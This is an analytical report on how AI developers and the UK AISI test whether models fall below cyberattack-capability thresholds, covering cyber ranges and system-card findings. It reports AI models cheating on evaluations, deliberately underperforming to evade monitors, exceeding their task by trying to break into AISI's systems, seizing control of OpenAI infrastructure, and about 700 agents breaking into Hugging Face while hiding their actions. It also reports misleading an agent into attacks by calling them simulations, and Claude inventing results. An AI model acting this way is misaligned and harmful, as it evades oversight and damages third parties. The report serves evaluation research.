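AISI also runs cyber ranges. In The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks contain vulnerabilities, and nobody defends them.

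In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and a later version also completed Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. On 1 December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, which was meant to be much harder.

| Range | Model | Results published | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
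| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The model was told to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research network, starting with no login details or hints. AISI spent five months building the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant a route to the goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del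 Reino Unido*.

AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An expert on the $500,000 salary that Google's researchers used in their study of attack costs would earn $168 in about 40 minutes.

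AISI's caveats are substantial:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated endpoint protection, but no security team or AI system responded to incidents.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, was off because it didn't work well with the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
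- A router was misconfigured, which gave the models more access than AISI intended.

The router error matters most for interpreting the result. AISI had meant the models to take over the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let them fake connections from inside the network and reach protected servers directly, though still without passwords. The runs therefore show what the Astra models can do from inside a network, but provide very little evidence about whether they could have got in.

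The safeguards caveat matters for estimating what a member of the public could do with Astra, but it matters less for an inability argument, which is by definition about the model without safeguards. In some other ways, the test was harder than a real attack. AISI gave the models no internet access or human help, and the network had none of the forgotten old machines that real companies accumulate.

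### Why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to carry out a certain attack. If it is unable, it always fails the test. If it is able, it still fails 80% of the time with a small token budget but only 10% of the time with a large one. After one failure with the small budget, the chance that the model is able is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

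The developer started at 50%, so it has learned almost nothing. After one failure with the large budget, the chance falls to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but The Last Ones shows how much the token budget can affect results. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them all as unable to complete it.

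The difficulty of the test matters as much as the effort. Harmless models can pass a test that is too easy, which leaves the developer unable to tell them from dangerous ones, and a dangerous model can fail if the test is harder than the attack the developer is worried about. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but that network was much better protected than a freight company with an unpatched server. Sol also succeeded on some of Irregular's hard challenges. Its failures on Zero Energy support little more than the claim that it couldn't reliably take over a hardened network in those conditions.

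One genuine success is enough to refute a claim that a model can't do something. But it refutes the claim only for the conditions tested, so Astra's results don't show that it can break in from outside or evade a security team. Even repeated successes leave the success rate uncertain, since a model that solved Zero Energy only 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of solving it 12 times in a row.

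Evaluators also have to check that a model succeeded without cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried it in some runs, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the test software. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about it afterwards is unreliable, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the transcripts of its published evaluations and believe that no successful cheating affected the results.

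Cheating can still be evidence of ability. In one AISI test, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed, and a grader would rightly score the task as unsolved. But a developer that cited that score as a sign of weakness would be overlooking the attempted break-in, which is the most important thing in the transcript.

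### Saturated tests and undefended networks

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't show how much better they are. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. AISI's short tasks became saturated in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

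A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it gives only a minimum for a strong model's capability, so a developer can't use it to argue that the model can't do something harder. New tests take time to build and may not stay useful for long. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the models got through it the first time AISI tried them.

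Critics of these tests usually argue that a high score is weak evidence of real-world danger. AISI partly agrees. It says its evidence doesn't show how models would do against defended, real-world systems, and that a real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace anyone watching it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

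But many organisations aren't hardened. Judging by the security that the NCSC usually encounters, Haigh thinks the newest models may well be able to break into some British companies' networks without human help. He expects that defenders could detect such attacks, which helps only if they react in time. Zero Energy's lack of a security team is therefore a strong objection to using its results as evidence about a well-run bank, but a weak one for a small company that has no security team either.

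AISI also has some evidence from a real system, which partly addresses the objection that test targets are artificial. Its engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform. For under £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This was a friendly inspection and nobody tried to stop the model, but nobody had planted the flaw.

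A third weakness is judgement. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview, and they rated it excellent at several kinds of vulnerability detection but only mediocre at judging whether a command was safe to run. That could hinder a model working alone. It would matter less to a skilled criminal, who could supply the judgement and leave the searching to the model. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy can't establish how much such an attacker would achieve with them.

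Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, fix the network isolation in Zero Energy, and test models starting from both outside and inside the network. More realistic tests also bring dangers. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026. Running tests without internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, reduces that risk but makes them less realistic, because a real attacker would have access.

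## Checking developers' findings that models were below the threshold

AISI and other outside bodies test models, but the developer decides whether a model is below its threshold. It usually announces this finding in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A reader can ask six questions to check whether the scores in a card support its conclusion:

- Threshold: which wording did the developer compare the model with?
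- Risk models: which attackers, methods and targets does the finding cover?
- Tests: which parts of an attack did they measure, and how realistic were they?
- Elicitation: did the testers remove refusals and give the model the tools and budget an attacker would have?
- Rule: what score would have led to the opposite finding, and did the developer choose it before testing?
- Outside review: who else tested the model, under what conditions, and did they agree?

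The rule for which scores count as "below the threshold" is the easiest part for developers to leave out. Without it, a developer can count both 30% and 80% as below the threshold, and a reader has no basis for objecting.

### From o1 to GPT-5

OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024 under the first version of its Preparedness Framework and rated it Low for cybersecurity, the lowest of the framework's four levels. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the American and British AI safety institutes tested the model together before release, which gave both governments a chance to check OpenAI's assessment. The institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers the agent design they used and the limitations of their results.

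In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no practical part in its safety work. Since then it has only been able to report in a system card that a model is "not High", whether the model is harmless or just short of the threshold.

ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, followed in July 2025. OpenAI had just rebuilt its set of CTF tasks, removing trivial ones and adding recent ones. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so OpenAI retested two older models, o3 and o4-mini, for comparison. With 12 attempts at each task, ChatGPT agent did about as well as the older models. On two cyber range scenarios, none of the three models succeeded without help or with a rough plan of the attack. All three solved both scenarios when OpenAI gave them part of the code.

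OpenAI concluded that there was "minimal capability difference" between ChatGPT agent and its earlier models. The argument from this comparison is only as strong as the earlier finding that o3 was below the threshold. The success with partial code, like success with an expert's hints, is evidence about how the model could help experts rather than novices.

For biological weapons, OpenAI treated the same system as having High capability and relied on safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post from AI Lab Watch, describes this as the first time OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing". For cyber, OpenAI still relied on the argument that the system's capabilities were below the threshold.

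GPT-5 came out in August and scored 27% on the CTF tasks. When OpenAI later rescored its range, GPT-5 failed all four scenarios for which the company gave a result. Irregular found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 11 of 17 medium ones and 1 of 6 hard ones. It planned better than earlier models, but sometimes didn't follow the right approach after identifying it. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 "still falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool".

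### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI gave a much fuller argument that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it released in November 2025, was below the threshold. It analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It matched these skills with three tests.

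The first was a set of professional-level CTF tasks. OpenAI ran each task 16 times and reported pass@12, which counts a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solved each task on 11% of its attempts would score about 75%, so a high score doesn't show that a model solves the tasks reliably.

The second was CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in open-source web applications. OpenAI used 34 of its 40 challenges. The model had to find each flaw without a description of it or access to the application's source code. Here OpenAI calculated the share of single attempts that succeeded, to measure consistency.

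The third was OpenAI's own cyber range. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries. Under this rule, a model with a 5% chance of success on each try still has a 44% chance of failing the scenario, so small differences between models' results on the range mean little.

| Model | CTF tasks | CVE-Bench | Range scenarios passed | Irregular's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Similar to o3 | – | 0 of 2 | – |
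| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27% | – | 0 of 4 | 29 of 41 challenges |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 76% | 80% | 9 of 11 | 26 of 41 challenges |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Below OpenAI's mark for High | About 69% | 7 of 11 | 73–100% success, by type of challenge |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | OpenAI's best to date | 87% | 8 of 11 | 49–80% success; 0 full scenarios |

The range figures for the last three models come from an 11-scenario set that OpenAI used in December.

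Codex-Max nearly tripled GPT-5's CTF score in three months. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who review such evidence, still found that the model did not meet the criteria for High. OpenAI said the model was not consistent enough, writing that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are "incompatible" with the scaled operations that define High.

Irregular rated Codex-Max about equal to GPT-5 or slightly weaker, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that the model was below the threshold but adds little support for it. OpenAI attributed much of the model's improvement to compaction, a feature that lets a model continue a long task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. OpenAI allowed the model up to ten context windows in its own tests, whereas Irregular had too little time to experiment with compaction and did not make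 full use of it.

OpenAI disclosed this problem in the card. The advisory group also recommended harder tests, faster investment in safeguards, and continued work to ensure outside testers draw out a model's full abilities. It suggested considering whether the framework's two routes to High were the only ones worth assessing.

### GPT-5.2 and the missing pass mark

The next two findings came in December, when OpenAI was warning that its upcoming models might reach High. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was about as capable as Codex-Max in the company's own tests and therefore did not reach High. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 percentage points lower than Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI noted that Codex-Max could work across several context windows.

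Irregular's average scores, by contrast, were higher for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for Codex-Max. They rose from 37% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 41% to 83% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 43% to 73% on evading detection. Irregular may have used easier challenges the second time or underestimated Codex-Max the first time. OpenAI gave no explanation in the card. If Irregular had underestimated Codex-Max, the outside evidence for November's finding was even weaker than it looked.

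GPT-5.2-Codex followed on 18 December. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) called it very capable in cybersecurity and expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", but again kept the model below High because it lacked consistency. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI described as strong but short of its threshold.

OpenAI did not publish its pass marks, but these statements suggest lower bounds for them. OpenAI said that Codex-Max's 76% on the CTF tasks did not reach its threshold for potentially High capability, so that mark was presumably above 76%. The mark for CVE-Bench must have been above 87%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI repeated the statement about CVE-Bench but not the one about CTF tasks. The model may have passed the CTF mark, or an editor may have cut the sentence, and readers could tell which if OpenAI had published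 the marks.

Consistency does matter to some attackers. If a break-in needs ten consecutive steps and each works 87% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only about 25% of the time, and a failed step may alert the defenders. But a gang that attacks thousands of separate websites could ignore the failures. Fouad Matin of OpenAI made the best case for the company's view when he said that "in any defended environment", brute-force attacks of this kind "would be caught pretty easily", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. His argument doesn't cover small companies that nobody is defending.

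The outside evidence on GPT-5.2-Codex was better. Irregular tested the model with compaction on and ran CyScenarioBench, in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. It solved none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model had the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt when something went wrong. This supports the claim that the model couldn't run a whole attack alone, though Irregular added that other tools and prompts might be needed to find its upper limit.

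Irregular also judged that the model could reduce bottlenecks in vulnerability research, help moderately skilled attackers, and help experts with narrow tasks. OpenAI's threshold refers to *removing* bottlenecks to scaling, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but the result depends heavily on the difference between reducing bottlenecks and removing them.

### What a pass would have shown

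OpenAI wrote in its late-2025 cards that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If that is right, a model that does poorly on any one of them is below High, but OpenAI needs more evidence to classify a model that excels on all three.

OpenAI had reasons not to treat a pass on these tests as proof that a model is High. CTF tasks follow scripted routes, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the range had no defenders and less clutter than a real network. All three limits make the tests easier than a serious attack, so a model could do well on them and still fail against a hardened target. But if a developer has only such tests, no result could show that a model is High, and the developer would have to build harder tests or rely on judgement. Until better evidence arrives, the cautious choice is to treat a model that excels on every available test as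 High. OpenAI did something similar in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's claim that all three skills are "necessary" is harder to defend. Under the framework, a model reaches High by automating whole attacks *or* by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, but in the cards OpenAI required all three skills for either route. A model that excelled at finding and exploiting flaws but couldn't run an attack from start to finish would meet the framework's wording but fail the test in the cards.

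OpenAI justified the stricter rule with its analysis of past incidents, but it did not name the incidents in the cards. NotPetya would fit poorly, because its attackers used a leaked exploit rather than discovering one themselves. No known cyber incident comes near the framework's dollar figure for severe harm, so the company must have used a looser meaning of "severe" here. The analysis also concerns attacks by people. Gangs needed consistency partly because each attempt took up scarce time, and a model that reduces the time people spend on each attempt weakens that constraint.

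Irregular's figures for the average cost of each success are the closest thing in these cards to a measure of scale. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average was $5.90 for vulnerability challenges, $17.90 for evasion and $32.80 for network attacks. A real break-in would probably cost more than a test challenge, but a developer worried about mass attacks could still track these costs from one model to the next and say what cost would be too low. OpenAI published the figures without drawing any conclusion from them.

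### Anthropic's findings without a threshold

In 2025 Anthropic tested its models' ability to carry out cyber operations but had no formal threshold for that ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's description of it alongside other companies' thresholds, but a model that met the description would not have triggered a fixed set of safeguards. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic concluded that neither model showed catastrophically risky cyber abilities.

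A developer's finding that a model was below the threshold is hard to check. No agreed test result defined "catastrophically risky", so a reader could compare the new models with older ones but couldn't say how close the new models were to that level of risk. Two careful evaluators could disagree about the same scores without either having made a mistake.

Because Anthropic had no cyber threshold, its finding also had less effect than OpenAI's. At OpenAI, a finding of "not High" meant that the High safeguards weren't required. At Anthropic, no cyber score would have triggered predefined safeguards, so the finding mainly described the company's opinion of the risk. Anthropic could still add protections whenever it wanted, and it had less reason to argue about which side of a line a model was on. But outsiders could not point to a commitment that required Anthropic to act if a model's score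 was dangerous.

### How one finding can decide a release

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels. Google reasons that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to the harms the framework covers.

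The consequences of the finding are easiest to see by comparing the two outcomes for cyber:

| | Below the cyber threshold | At the cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Why Google accepts the risk | The model lacks the necessary abilities | Safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough |
| Safety case | Not required | Required to inform the assessment of remaining risk |
| Assessment of safeguards | Not required | Required before external release |
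| Protection of the model's weights | No level required for cyber | A recommended level, or another that Google judges adequate |

A model just above the threshold gets much more scrutiny than one just below it, even though the difference between them may be smaller than the error in the tests. Google's alert threshold and its "cannot rule out" label make this difference in scrutiny less abrupt, and Google sometimes adds protections before a model reaches the threshold. But Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was over the alert threshold and below the capability threshold, and its release depended on the argument that it was below the capability threshold, which needed no safety case under the framework.

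The rule is sound if the threshold is in the right place. But Google defines its cyber threshold by expected harm, so it is nearly true by definition that a model below it won't add severe harm. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the staff judged the harm correctly.

Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may conclude that a model is below High and recommend no further action if its automated test scores stay below marks that OpenAI set in advance. OpenAI says that smaller or adjusted versions of a model found to be below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability.

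Besides judging GPT-5.2-Codex to be below the High threshold, OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for operational help with cyber abuse and monitored its use. The model, which OpenAI considered its most capable at hacking, followed the cyber policy in 92.1% of tests based on real usage, compared with 96.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These safeguards were the remaining protection if OpenAI was wrong to place the model below High, but that placement meant they did not have to meet the High standard.

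### Which steps the cards leave out

OpenAI answers the first three questions on the checklist reasonably well in its late-2025 cards. It quotes the threshold, describes the skills an attacker needs and is unusually frank about each test's weaknesses. It is much less specific about which attackers the finding covers. For example, the only information on how much GPT-5.2-Codex would speed up an expert is Irregular's brief judgement.

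On elicitation, OpenAI published the number of attempts and acknowledged that its scores were probably lower bounds. Its framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. But the cyber section of the GPT-5.2-Codex card gives no refusal rate, even though OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some hacking requests, which could have lowered its scores. In the biology section of the GPT-5.2 Thinking card, OpenAI reported that refusals had lowered one score and recalculated it with refusals counted as passes.

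The biggest omission is the rule for deciding which test results would be too high for a model to count as below the threshold. OpenAI says in its framework that it sets its cutoffs in advance, which is good practice, but outsiders cannot confirm that a cutoff stayed the same after the results came in. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro is easier to check on this point because readers know that the model failed all 13 full attacks, although Google has not published how many successes would have been too many. Anthropic's 2025 findings had neither a formal threshold nor a cutoff.

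Developers also set the terms of outside review. OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing if the company decides that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) criticised the first version of the framework as "self-policed and self-defined", and warned that business interests could influence its ratings. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the second version only requests evaluations and lets OpenAI's chief executive decide whether they happen. That seems too strong, because the framework states that every covered model goes through the automated tests before release. However, OpenAI's own advisory group decides in doubtful cases whether a model is covered.

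OpenAI says it may redact or summarise its results to protect intellectual property or safety. In the ChatGPT agent card, it explained that its internal report on biological safeguards included details that could help attackers. That concern is a good reason to withhold a working exploit or the solution to a private test, but not a pass mark. If OpenAI had said that a score of 90% on CVE-Bench would worry it, attackers would have gained nothing, and critics could have asked why 87% was acceptable.

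## Recognising when inability can no longer be claimed

Seven weeks after OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High, it released a successor that it treated as High. Warning signs usually appear before an inability argument fails, in test scores, the rate of progress and sometimes real attacks.

### Signs that the argument is failing

The easiest sign to spot is a saturated test. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI could still point to some of Sol's failures on this test, but Astra had none.

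Fast progress can undermine the argument while the scores still look acceptable. The score of OpenAI's models on its CTF tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The odds of success, or successes per failure, rose about 8.6 times, from 0.37 to 3.2. Another increase by the same factor would have brought the score to 96% by February 2026. Two results from models with different tools are weak evidence of a trend, but a developer needs time to build safeguards for its next model, and on this trend OpenAI had about three months.

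Evidence from a real attack avoids doubts about whether a test was realistic, but investigators still have to work out what the model contributed. In August 2026, hackers got the coding agent Cursor to treat a break-in as a simulation and used it to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The hackers evidently found the agent useful, but how much uplift it gave them depends on whether they could have broken in without it.

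Low scores also become less reliable as models get better at recognising and gaming tests. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. The evidence for inability consists of failed tests, and deliberate underperformance is now a possible explanation for each failure, although neither finding shows that a model has hidden its hacking ability.

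### What "we cannot rule it out" changes

A developer can ask whether its tests show that a model has reached a threshold, or whether they rule that out. Unclear results mean the model counts as below the threshold under the first question, but are a reason for safeguards under the second. The second question moves the burden of proof from critics, who would have to show that the model is dangerous, to the developer, who has to show that it is weak.

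Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model has reached High. If they need to apply the High safeguards only when they are at least 90% sure that it has, they can release it without them. If they need to apply the safeguards unless they are at least 95% sure that it has not, they must apply them. The two rules give opposite answers whenever the estimated chance is between 5% and 90%, which probably includes most disputed models.

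The reviewer of a safety case is supposed to start by assuming that the system is unsafe. But a developer with poor tests can't rule out any capability, so a statement that it can't rule one out may reflect the quality of the tests more than the strength of the model. Such a finding is also hard to reverse, because moving the model back below the threshold would require convincing failures on tests that may already be saturated.

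### A spying campaign that Claude mostly ran

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a major spying operation, as ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* recounts. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and said in its own report on the campaign that the group had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, and people stepped in only for a few key decisions. The attackers had told Claude that it was helping a security firm with authorised tests.

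Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. Anthropic was the only source for the figures and did not publish the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers on their networks. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those behind such reports of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

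The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because the share of the work Claude did doesn't measure uplift. If Claude did the tedious parts and people made the difficult decisions, the campaign is evidence of greater speed and scale, but it is little evidence of whether a novice could have run it.

Even on that sceptical reading, the campaign weakens the common argument that a model is below a threshold because it is inconsistent. In the same month, OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High because the model wasn't consistent enough. Claude wasn't consistent either, but a state group still found it worth using against some 30 targets, with people available to catch its mistakes. The disclosure didn't change the formal status of any Claude model, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold for the attack to trigger.

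### From a warning to a precaution

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High cyber capability. The evidence it published was the jump in capture-the-flag (CTF) scores. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main driver was the models' ability to work for long periods.

Eight days after the warning, OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below the High threshold. It was preparing safeguards for High models in advance, but it still used test results to decide whether to treat each release as High.

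That changed with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule this out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. The decision was therefore based on the lack of a convincing failure. GPT-5.2-Codex had already scored 87% on CVE-Bench, which left a better model little room to fail.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the rule. If OpenAI had asked in December whether it could rule out High, GPT-5.2-Codex might well have been the first model it treated as High.

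### Mythos Preview and a decision outside the thresholds

Anthropic restricted its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, without using a cyber threshold. Anthropic said in the model's *System Card* (7 April 2026) that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its cyber abilities. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

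According to a footnote in the card, this decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The formal assessment contained no reason for the most restrictive release decision Anthropic had made.

The finding is close to the zero-day test for OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic's summary doesn't establish that the exploits were of every severity or worked in many hardened systems, so we can't conclude from it that Mythos Preview met that test. OpenAI later called Astra its first Critical model, but Astra wasn't necessarily the first model from any developer to have such abilities.

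Anthropic used its discretion well here by acting on strong evidence without waiting for a threshold. That discretion gives less assurance about the next case, because the policy would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model more widely.

Anthropic had also been using an early version of the model internally since 24 February, six weeks before it published the card. Before that use began, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. This was its first such review before wide internal use of a model.

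### Astra, from doubt to designation

After February, OpenAI still made inability arguments, but about the Critical level. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it wrote that the models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but had been unable in testing to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

That argument held for one more model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

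While the designation was still in doubt, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. But a developer can only test a model that it has already partly trained, so a final designation always comes too late for some of that work. OpenAI started these measures 25 days earlier than if it had waited for the designation.

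Even this was late in one respect. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra had gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately.

By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence. It worried that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attack.

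Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Against the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox, which is meant to contain malicious web pages, and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. Against the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results fit the wording of the Critical threshold much better than a benchmark of known flaws does. However, they cover only a few systems, while the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI based its designation on its evidence as a whole. A gap like this would seriously weaken an inability argument, but it matters less for a designation, because if OpenAI is wrong, it has protected a weaker model too heavily.

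### An attack that no user asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. Yeni Şafak reported that roughly 700 agents took part, communicating with each other and trying to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

Developers wrote their cyber thresholds mainly for human misuse, but no malicious user was involved in the Hugging Face case. An inability argument, if true, would still have covered it, because a model that can't break into a company can't do so on its own initiative either. Once that argument fails, the developer needs separate answers for criminals using the model and for the model exceeding its instructions. OpenAI now lists these as distinct paths to severe harm.

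The intrusion also happened during a test, which the thresholds weren't designed to cover. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model before release. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. But those safeguards can't help if testers switch them off to measure a model's full ability, so testing for a dangerous capability can itself cause the harm.

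OpenAI responded partly by measuring what its models attempt. It gave them very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. This is evidence that Astra won't attack in such conditions, but an inability argument has to show that a model would fail even if it tried.

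In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber evaluations.

### What developers claim about their newest models

OpenAI has continued to use its top cybersecurity rating, Critical. It gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. It then gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it launched on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

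Outside testers disagreed about whether GPT-6.2 Astra was an advance. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that AISI placed it at the frontier for cyber, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. He suggests that OpenAI may need a fifth level above Critical. Without one, a model that barely reaches Critical gets the same cyber rating as one far above it, and there is no higher threshold that a model could be said to stay below.

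Anthropic still claims that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, does not reach its Tier 2 for cyber. A Tier 2 model can run cyber operations entirely by itself, develop new attack methods and adapt to stay inside a network. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog thezvi, asks what results would have changed the company's mind.

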